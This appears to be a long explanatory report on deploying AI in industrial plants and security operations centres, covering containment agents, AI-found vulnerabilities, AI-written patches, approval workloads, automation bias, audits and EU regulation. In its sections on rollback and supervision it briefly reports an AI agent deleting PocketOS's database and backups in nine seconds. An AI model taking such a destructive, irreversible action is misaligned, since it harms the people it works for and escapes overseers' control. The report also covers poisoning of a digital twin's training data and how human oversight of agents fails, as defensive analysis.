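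In 50 simulated runs of a water treatment plant, BALLAST cut the share of an attacker's probes that reached real equipment from 99.5% to 14.8%. The plant never left its safe limits, whereas a similar learned defense without its digital twin caused five violations. But each run lasted only half an hour, and Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that the true violation rate could still be up to 5.8% of runs, or about one violation every nine hours. A simpler defense that changed addresses only when triggered had one violation, so BALLAST's advantage over it could be chance.

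The twin can also be wrong. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the data used to retrain it, the twin approved an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials. Additional checks, including one that compared the water flowing in and out with the change in the tank's level, reduced this to 12.1%. BALLAST does not stop an attacker who already knows a controller's real address, or one who falsifies sensor readings and command records so that the reported flows still match the reported change in level.

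Fixed rules like those in ADS-OT are easier to verify, but an engineer has to anticipate each danger. A forecast can catch an action that is safe at first but becomes dangerous minutes later, but only if the model is accurate. A plant could use both and let the fixed rules override the forecast. Neither study supports automatically isolating a controller, since the simulated defenses mostly made milder changes.

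### What the zero-trust guide adds

On April 29, 2026, CISA and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Under zero trust, defenders assume an attacker is already inside the network, so they don't trust any device or user just because of its location. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* notes that the guide has to reconcile this approach with plants' need for safety and continuous operation.

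According to the trade magazine 24x7, the guide describes segmentation as a policy that owners can adjust and enforce over time, instead of a layout they design once. It also suggests isolating individual assets, for example by separating control systems from safety systems. An agent could then respond to an intrusion by tightening one of these boundaries, such as the one between a contractor's gateway and the control network, while the controllers keep running.

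The guide also warns against directly connecting the systems that manage office and plant accounts. If an engineer who works in both places has separate accounts, an agent that automatically disables their compromised office account cannot lock them out of the plant's controls.

### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

AI also finds flaws in software before attackers use them. The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software. By May, verifying, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on progress, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software as of November 2.

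| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck judges the same project more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which gained nearly 12,000 findings after early September but only 15 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks this criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and concludes that part of it holds but part rests on a misreading. The public figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

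Maintainers have not received most of the 37,966 candidates, so it is unfair to them to compare that total with the 217 fixes. They have patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. But the backlog is also growing by Anthropic's own figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, and in November the dashboard listed 629. Over that period, the AI found about 57 new candidates for each additional patch.

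More computing power produces more candidate flaws, but a person must then reproduce each one, decide whether an attacker could reach it, and write a fix that does not disturb other functions. The longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first, and VulnCheck counts more than 1,600 duplicates. AI ratings are also unreliable for deciding which findings to handle first. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

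Reporting findings without human review leaves maintainers to check them. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 findings this way, and in October it launched a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human validation of findings had become the bottleneck. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports through this service. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they judged whether a flaw was real, not whether the maintainers would consider it worth fixing.

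### How to check a patch that AI wrote

AI could shorten the queue by writing the patches as well, but a bad patch may hide the flaw it was meant to fix. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws disclosed in spring 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the software does.

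The success rate was low. Some patches fixed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers, at the password manager company 1Password, conclude that a highly automated process is currently more likely to change the software's behavior, add flaws or hide existing flaws than to repair them.

The study deliberately used complicated flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and people looked at disagreements. If both models overlooked the same defect, the patch may have received too high a score. The graders could compare patches with the official fixes, which a company patching a new flaw would not have.

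Suppose a plant's alarm software crashes when it receives a message longer than 255 characters, and an attacker can use the crash to take over the software. An AI-written patch discards every longer message. The attack now fails, and the existing tests pass because they use only short messages. But one real alarm lists many valves and is 300 characters long, so operators never see it.

To catch such an error, the tester should first confirm that the attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, then try variants of the attack, including other routes to the same code. The tester should also run both versions on recorded normal traffic and investigate every difference, which would reveal the missing alarm. An engineer who knows the software still has to judge whether the patch removes the cause. AI can write many of these tests, but a different person or model should choose what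 they cover.

### Why plants wait for a maintenance window

A good patch can still take months to reach a controller. Anthropic's published findings include a serious flaw in open62541, open-source software that industrial devices use to exchange data. After the maintainers release a fix, each device manufacturer has to build it into its own software, and each plant has to test the result. Ghanem describes a controller that has run a packaging line for fifteen years and restarts only once a year, during a planned outage.

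Waiting is often reasonable. Suppose the next planned outage is six months away, an extra stop would cost $500,000 and an attack through the flaw would cost $2 million. The plant pays for the extra stop whether or not an attack would have come, so stopping early is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack before the outage is above

500,000 / 2,000,000 = 25%

Few flaws reach that level. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knows of only two that attackers have used, although many of the 442 are recent. But a flaw in a controller that attackers are already targeting could easily pass 25%. If an attack could injure people, the plant should not use this calculation to decide.

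While the plant waits for an outage to install a patch, it can often block access to the flaw. If only one engineering workstation needs the vulnerable service, a firewall rule can reject all other connections without a controller restart. AI can help identify which newly published flaws affect the plant's equipment and prepare tests on a spare controller, so that more patches are ready when the outage begins.

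### Five limits on automatic action

A company that lets AI contain attacks or install patches should enforce limits outside the model, through permissions and ordinary software. The first limit is a staged rollout, in which the agent might install a patch on 10 office machines, then 100, then the rest, with a check after each stage for crashes and missing functions. The first group should include every important type of machine, since 10 identical laptops won't reveal a problem with the payroll server. Ghanem recommends giving AI authority in stages too, starting with advice and then automating only passive, reversible actions such as extra logging.

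A rate limit reduces the damage from errors that testing missed. If the agent may isolate five laptops an hour, a faulty rule that flags all 10,000 of a company's laptops will disconnect only five in the first hour. In a real outbreak on 50 laptops, the same limit would leave 45 connected, so the system should alert an analyst who can raise the limit as soon as the agent makes a sixth request. The limit has to cover all agents together, because ten agents with separate limits of five could disconnect 50 laptops an hour.

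Temporary actions should expire automatically. If an agent blocks a contractor's remote connection to the plant and everyone forgets about it, the contractor will be unable to connect and help when a machine breaks down months later. A two-hour block that an analyst can renew avoids this. The firewall should time the block, because if the agent timed it and then crashed, the block would remain. An attacker might wait out the two hours, so the analyst needs a warning before the block ends. Wrongly isolating a laptop does little harm, so it is safer to keep a laptop isolated until someone has looked at it.

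Staff should test rollback before an emergency. PocketOS had recent backups, but the command that deleted the data deleted them too. Backups should be somewhere the agent's account cannot reach, and staff should regularly restore one to a spare machine and time the process. They should also practice recovering a machine that has lost its network connection or will not start, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers.

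Finally, the company needs a list of equipment the agent may never touch. In a plant, it should include the safety instrumented systems, the controllers and the operators' screens. In an office, it might include the backups and the servers that handle everyone's logins. The agent's account should have no permission to change anything on the list. Attackers may prefer these machines if they know the machines won't be isolated automatically, so alerts about them should go straight to a person.

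## Supervision that catches errors

Permissions and rate limits stop an AI system from taking forbidden actions, but people still have to catch its bad choices among the permitted ones, and they often fail. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that analysts who could see an AI agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails falsely marked harmless, while analysts working without the agent missed 17%.

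### Approving, watching and auditing

A person can check an AI's action before it happens, interrupt it while it is under way, or review it later.

| Arrangement | Time it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Staff time for each request, while the action waits | Wrong actions, before they do harm | Actions the AI should have proposed but didn't |
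| Watching with a veto | Constant attention, and a reaction faster than the harm | Wrong actions with visible effects | Fast actions, and quiet ones such as closing an alert |
| Auditing afterwards | As many hours as the company chooses, with no delay to the action | Errors that repeat, including failures to act | Rare errors, and any damage already done |

Analysts can approve or reject only the actions an AI proposes. If an agent wrongly closes the password spray alert, it never proposes disabling the account, so the analyst has nothing to reject. The SOC could require approval for closures too, but in the earlier triage example analysts would have to review about 9,900 closures a day, which is the work the agent was meant to save them.

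If nobody responds, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, whereas one that a person can only veto goes ahead. A veto therefore suits isolating a laptop at 3 a.m., and approval suits changing the plant's network.

A veto is useful only if the harm develops more slowly than a person reacts. An operator can intervene when a tank warms by half a degree a minute, but nobody could have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

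### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose a SOC's agent asks for approval of 400 actions during a day shift. Two analysts work eight hours each, and half of their time goes to other tasks, which leaves 480 minutes. Checking a request properly takes 5 minutes, so

requests they can check = 480 / 5 = 96

The other 304 requests still need an answer. If the analysts spread their time evenly across all 400, each request gets 1.2 minutes, enough to read the agent's summary but not to look at the logs. If they check 96 properly and approve the rest without checking them, and 2% of all requests are wrong, they will examine about two of the eight wrong ones, but the records will show 400 human approvals in both cases.

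Averages also understate the workload during a real attack, when the agent might send 60 requests in ten minutes and two analysts can properly check only four in that time.

Hiring is one solution, but checking everything would take about 2,000 staff minutes a day. Asking for fewer approvals is usually better. If 310 of the 400 requests are to isolate ordinary laptops, the SOC can let the agent do that within limits. Staff then approve fewer actions, but they have more than 5 minutes for each of the remaining 90 requests and can check the dangerous ones properly.

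A manager can spot the problem by measuring how long approvals take and how often analysts refuse. A median approval time of ten seconds means few analysts are opening the evidence. A refusal rate of zero is harder to interpret, since the agent may be good. The manager can test whether analysts catch errors by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue, with the actions disabled.

### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

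Bono's trial is the best measurement so far of how professional analysts work with a triage agent. It tested a Microsoft agent, not yet on general release, that handles emails users report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and had no AI.
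- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with those it rated malicious at the front.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Eleven of the 93 were malicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

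The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to measure how analysts react to its mistakes. Each queue contained two fake agent ratings, one marking a malicious email as harmless and one marking a harmless email as malicious, both with plausible but false reasons.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the F1 score for their verdicts, a measure of accuracy, rose 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures are based on the assumptions that the agent makes no mistakes and that it closes every email it rates harmless without showing it to anyone, as the product normally does. About 83% of the gain in speed came from this filtering, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

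A buyer should expect somewhat less. Bono reports that the agent's precision and recall were close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, so about one in five of its malicious verdicts is wrong, and it judges about one in five malicious emails harmless. With an agent that accurate and the original 12% share of malicious emails, analysts were 5 times as fast and F1 rose by 48%. With a 20% share, they were 3.1 times as fast. These are still large improvements, and the agent may have become more accurate since.

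### Malicious and benign verdicts

The trial also compared the aware and control groups on each kind of verdict, including the planted mistakes.

| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Missed the error | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Missed the error | 46% | 17% |

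Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, because the differences in the top two rows could be due to chance. The aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. But each analyst saw only one false malicious verdict, so the evidence is limited. The 6-point difference is compatible with anything from a 13-point improvement to a 25-point deterioration.

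The analysts exercised independent judgment, but they still weren't a good safeguard. They accepted more than half of the AI's false malicious verdicts, and made about as many of the same mistakes when they worked without AI. If a malicious verdict had led straight to disabling someone's account, an analyst's review would have prevented fewer than half of the mistakes.

Benign verdicts clearly influenced the analysts. They agreed with the agent 21 percentage points more often when it was right and 29 points more often when it was wrong. Some of this trust was reasonable, since Bono had told them that 95% of benign verdicts were correct. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the aware group saw the benign verdicts after the malicious ones, when they may have been tired.

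Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent close such emails itself, since analysts tend to agree with it. But the analysts still caught 54% of the false harmless verdicts, and nobody would catch any with automatic closure, which weakens the argument. Suppose 1,000 reported emails include 120 malicious ones, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It rates 880 emails harmless, and 24 of those are malicious. At the trial's rates, the SOC's options compare as follows.

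| Who reviews the 880 emails | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 11 | 120 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 4 | 300 |

If each review takes two minutes, either kind of review requires about 29 hours, plus time for false alarms. Many companies would reasonably choose automatic closure for ordinary staff, since the agent still finds 96 of the 120 malicious emails. For people who can approve large payments or administer the network, a review with the verdict hidden may be worth the extra work.

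### Automation bias in other studies

Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It includes acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that a system fails to flag. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

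*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which American military cadets and members of the general public did an identification task with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of the cadets followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public. Neither a background in AI nor a better score in the practice round clearly made people less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets may have had more relevant training or taken the task more seriously, so a company can't assume that a course on AI would have the same effect.

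How confident an AI sounds can also affect whether people catch its errors. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people without professional security experience looked for phishing emails or network intrusions, both alone and with a language model. The model helped overall, but people accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Some participants did better alone after working with the model, so AI assistance does not necessarily erode skill, at least within one session. The study used older models and only a few examples per person.

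Analysts are aware of the danger. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organizations, who rated over-reliance as the highest of five risks from language models in almost every interview. A few admitted that they did not always verify the output. One SOC manager said the habit forms when the model works well for a while, someone skips a review because it is easier, and then "they skip it again and again". Others blamed fatigue, time pressure and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision.

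Many interviewees wanted the model to explain its reasoning so they could check it. But one pointed out that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, which would make the answer more convincing. The planted verdicts in Bono's trial had this problem, since each came with a plausible reason.

There is some evidence that analysts keep control when they use language models. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. They used it mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. But an analyst who relies on the model's wrong interpretation of a log can still make the wrong decision.

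None of these experiments tested plant operators. The nearest evidence is from aviation and other monitoring work, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes both kinds of automation bias among people using non-AI systems. Unlike SOC analysts, plant operators can often check a claim against the physical equipment. CISA and its partners recommend training them to do so by independent means, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

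### Why random audits rarely find missed attacks

An audit of closed alerts can look rigorous and still prove almost nothing. If 1% of an agent's closures were wrong, the probability that 299 random ones would all be right is

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

A SOC that reviews 299 randomly chosen closures and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all closures are wrong. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 25 hours.

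In the triage example, however, the agent closes about 9,900 alerts a day, and 1% of those is 99. Only 20 real alerts arrive each day, so the audit has ruled out something that could not have happened. Even a completely useless agent would probably pass. If it closed all 10,000 alerts, including the 20 real ones, 0.2% of the closures would be wrong, and the probability of finding no errors in 299 of them would be

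0.998²⁹⁹ = 0.55

A good agent's misses are even rarer. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of its closures is wrong, auditors would have to check about 30,000 and find no errors, which would take 2,500 hours.

Random audits are much better at finding common faults in how the agent works. If it searches the wrong log in 5% of its investigations, a sample of 299 will contain about 15 examples. Most of the alerts in those 15 investigations will have been harmless anyway, so an auditor who checks only the verdicts will mark them correct. The auditor should ask whether the evidence justified closing the alert.

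### Planting test attacks

To measure missed attacks, a SOC needs more attacks to look at, and it can create them. Staff imitate an attack harmlessly, for example by running a password spray against accounts made for the purpose, and record whether the agent escalates the resulting alert. If the agent missed 5% of such attacks, it would catch 59 in a row with a probability of

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

Catching 59 out of 59 attacks therefore shows a miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. A SOC that wants to allow for one miss has to plan for 93 attacks to support the same conclusion. If it keeps adding attacks until the result looks good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

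The result applies only to attacks like those planted. If all 59 are password sprays, the test doesn't measure how well the agent catches stolen invoices. If the SOC plants about 15 attacks of each of four types and the agent catches them all, the miss rate for any single type could be as high as 18%. At two attacks a week, the test takes about seven months. A new model version or a change to the agent's instructions makes the earlier results less relevant.

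The imitation attack also has to be realistic. Otherwise, an agent may learn to escalate any alert involving an account called "test-user", or to close the alert because the name suggests a drill. The attack should pass through the same logs and detection rules as a real one. Someone outside the team on duty should keep a list of the planted attacks, so that nobody shuts down a server over one of them or dismisses a real attack as a test.

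### Taking over in a plant

Operators who watch a learned controller need time to understand what has gone wrong before they can correct it. In the earlier heated tank example, the operator has 12 minutes between the alarm at 84 °C and the loss of the batch. Suppose reaching the screen takes 2 minutes, working out whether the controller or the sensor is at fault takes 5, and closing the valve takes 3. The operator then finishes after 10 minutes, 2 minutes before the batch would be lost.

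If the same fault sets off 20 other alarms and the operator spends 15 seconds reading each one, the response is delayed by 5 minutes and the batch spoils. Even if the extra alarms are all correct, they make the urgent one harder to find, so the plant should group alarms that share a cause and put the urgent one at the top.

A better procedure saves even more time. If engineers have established that closing the steam valve is always safe for this tank, the operator can close it first and diagnose the fault afterwards. That takes 5 minutes, or 10 with the extra alarms. CISA and its partners suggest showing the AI's performance on the screens operators already use, which also saves them from searching a separate system.

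Operators' attention is worth preserving. In SANS's 2026 industrial survey, operators noticed 20% of reported cyber incidents, while dedicated detection tools for industrial networks found 38% (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*).

### What the 15% figure measures

The same survey, which SANS published on November 10, 2026, is the source of the widely repeated figure that only 15% of industrial organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A week later, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, cited the figure in a report on AI-enabled attacks (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

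SANS asked its 696 respondents whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central SCADA or DCS control. The 15% figure is therefore a share of respondents, not of plants, and reflects opinions rather than test results. Most of the other 85% said they were partly capable or did not know, so they would not necessarily fail. Among those who gave a definite answer, a quarter said they were fully capable. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

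The question describes a situation much worse than an AI failure. A plant that switches off a learned controller usually still has its PLCs and screens, and often a conventional fallback. The 15% figure is more relevant to an attack that disables the whole control system, or to a plant that removed its conventional controls when it installed the AI.

Those who did not know could find out by trying. Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey, said, "An untested assumption is not a capability." But only 29% of respondents said their organizations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% said their organizations had never formally tested them, Hinton reports. Drills often leave out the people who would do the work. Security leaders told SANS that corporate IT security staff must attend 83% of exercises, but plant managers and frontline operators only 58%, according to Zorz.

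### Practicing manual control

People lose manual skill when an AI does the work, and new employees may never acquire it. At the operators' old pace, running ENEOS's distillation column by hand for 48 hours would take 192 rounds of valve adjustments. After four years of automatic control, some of the people on shift may never have adjusted the valves by hand. Staff turnover makes this worse. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

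Regular practice uses little extra steam by comparison. Suppose a plant switches its controller off for one eight-hour shift a month, and manual control uses 67% more steam, as ENEOS's 40% saving implies. One shift is about 1% of the month, so the column's monthly steam use rises by about 0.7%. With five crews, however, each crew practices only every five months. Giving every crew a monthly turn would raise steam use by nearly 4%.

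The drill should start in calm conditions, with the safety systems active and an experienced operator present. This routine version does not prepare anyone to take over during a fault, so later drills can add a stuck sensor or a missing screen, preferably on a simulator. The plant should record how long each takeover takes and set its alarms using those times rather than estimates.

### Records for an investigator

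After an accident or a breach, an investigator has to find out what the AI did and who was supposed to be checking it. Suppose the log shows only that "admin" disabled the payroll account at 2:14 a.m. If the AI agent shares the administrator's account, the investigator can't tell whether the agent, an employee or an intruder did it.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for the AI | Did the AI act, or did someone else? |
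| Inputs, including searches that found nothing | What evidence did the AI have? |
| Outputs and commands, with timestamps | What did it do, and in what order? |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and its limits | Has the system changed since? |
| The approver's name, the evidence on their screen and the time they took | Did a person really check the action? |

CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs, outputs and timestamps under an identity separate from those of users and machines. The other records help with failures the trial and interviews revealed, such as approvals nobody had time to consider. The AI's account should not have permission to change or delete any of these records.

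The SOC or plant has to save the inputs and outputs when the AI acts, because rerunning a language model may produce a different answer. It should also save the model's own explanation, although this is weak evidence of why the model acted. If each triage investigation takes up 50 kilobytes, 10,000 investigations a day need about 180 gigabytes of storage a year, which is modest.

Someone also has to answer for the result. In an interview with Thurner and colleagues, a security chief asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?", and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. CISA and its partners say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and advise owners to assign roles before an incident. For each task, a company should name one person who may change the AI's limits and switch it off, such as the shift supervisor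 for the tank or the SOC manager for closed alerts. That person should also decide how many requests each approver receives. If an analyst approves a disastrous command after 1.2 minutes because 400 requests are waiting, the investigator should find out who set that workload.

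## What the law and the standards require now

The legal duties for an AI system in a plant or a SOC depend on whether the system is part of a regulated product, who uses it and what could happen if it fails. No single law covers every such system. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules, which differ considerably between a vision system that stops a robot arm, a model that helps run a water utility, and a SOC agent that can disable accounts.

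### A vision system that stops a robot arm

The EU's AI Act applies to AI in every sector. Its most demanding requirements are for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, if it is itself such a product, or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

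The vision system takes the first route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use almost the same product as an example, a camera system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A system with another purpose also counts if its failure would endanger people or property. For example, AI that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

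Under the original AI Act, the system's maker would have had to satisfy that law and machinery law together. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. For products in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly. For products in Section B, they reach the manufacturer only through the product's own law. Three parts of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery:

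- Article 6(1), which determines whether the system is high-risk.
- Article 60a, under which a country may allow tests of such systems in real conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and deal with transition and review.

The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by August 2, 2028. The required additions do not include the AI Act's duties for organizations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them. A factory owner's duties for the robot cell will therefore continue to come mainly from workplace safety law.

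The move affects only machinery. Pressure equipment is still in Section A, and under the Commission's draft, an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown is a safety component. If that equipment needs an outside assessment, the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to the system from August 2, 2028. A plant could have one safety system under each regime.

### The months before August 2028

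The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must use the old Machinery Directive through January 19 and the Regulation from the next day, with no overlap period. Some older documents give the start date as January 14, a mistake the EU corrected within a week of publishing the law.

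For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements, though it already contains some of its own. A machine with "self-evolving" control must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

According to a European Parliament summary, the Regulation also requires an outside assessment for six categories of product. A notified body, an organization that a government has authorized to assess products, does the assessment. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the two categories that concern AI. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the other is machines with such a system built in, though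 the assessment covers only that system. A robot builder who trains a vision model therefore needs an assessment of only the vision system.

It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it is, because the unpredictability comes from how machine learning works, not only from learning after installation. Manufacturers' associations complained that nobody had settled the term's meaning and asked for the AI provisions to be delayed by at least 24 months. They later dropped the request for a delay.

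The maker of the vision system may need a notified body either way. Protective devices that detect people are in Part B of the Regulation's list of higher-risk products. Manufacturers of Part B products can declare compliance without an outside assessment only if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonized standard is a European standard that gives products that follow it a legal presumption of compliance once the Commission has published its reference. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), existing standards will carry restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. An old standard for light curtains, for example, might not cover the camera's AI model.

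Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but according to the minutes, a product may also need a supplementary certificate for AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A manufacturer with a valid certificate should therefore check before January whether its product needs one.

Until harmonized standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may show compliance by using those written for the AI Act. But those standards are also late, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization that works on occupational risks, stresses that the essential safety requirements apply in full even without a standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and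 technology. For the vision system, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 is an obvious starting point.

The factory that buys the system can also take on a manufacturer's duties. The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine, even digitally, as its manufacturer. If the factory retrains the model on its own images without the supplier's agreement, and the change creates a hazard that requires new protective measures, the factory may have to arrange the assessment itself.

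### A model that helps run a water utility

A water utility's model can be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for Annex III systems apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than first planned.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system falls into this category only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is an organization that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities. The same model could therefore be high-risk in a large city and not in a small town. A vendor may not know which of its customers have been identified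 as critical, but a utility can require compliance in its contract without revealing its status.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, puts two water systems in the category: an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system, and a model that predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. It excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems work independently of it. It also excludes electricity demand forecasting.

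The boundary is less clear for models that inform a person's decision. The same page includes anomaly detection on an electricity grid when it supports decisions about shutdowns or grid stability, but excludes anomaly detection that a human operator checks. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, notes that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Whether the plant would stay safe if the model were wrong seems to matter more.

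Suppose a model lowers the pressure in water pipes at night to save electricity. If the pressure falls too far, contaminated groundwater can enter through leaks and make people ill. The draft guidelines and the amended AI Act both exclude systems that only optimize performance from the category of safety components. But the amended Act makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which count as safety components even if they only optimize performance (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text). The draft guidelines date from May, two months before that amendment, so a utility should not rely on them alone.

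An independent cutoff that keeps the pressure above a safe minimum would strengthen the case that the model is not high-risk, because the draft guidelines take backup systems into account. The utility should test the cutoff and record in writing why it considers the model not high-risk. If the model is high-risk, the utility itself must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the model, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

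A model already on the market before December 2, 2027, is exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so a utility could buy an identical system in 2028 that doesn't have to meet them. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Many water utilities are publicly owned and should find out whether they count as public authorities.

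The utility also has security duties now, whether or not its model is high-risk. NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important organizations, covers most medium-sized and large water suppliers, as well as many manufacturers, including makers of machinery, chemicals and food. Member states had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and many were late, so the exact duties depend on the country.

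### A SOC agent that can disable accounts

The AI Act imposes few requirements on the SOC agent. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The Commission's examples therefore exclude a system that monitors an energy company's networks and alerts security staff to intrusions.

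The system in that example operates independently of the equipment controlling the grid. An agent that can lock an operator out of a pump's controls could do much more harm, but its purpose is still cybersecurity, so the recital would probably exclude it from the critical infrastructure category too. According to the Commission's draft, however, the exclusion covers only critical infrastructure. If a manufacturer builds a similar agent into a machine, and the agent's failure could injure someone, it may be a safety component of that machine.

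A company can also make the agent high-risk by using it for another purpose. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so the agent could fall into that category if managers used its records of unusual logins to rate employees. The company must support its staff's understanding of AI whether or not the agent is high-risk.

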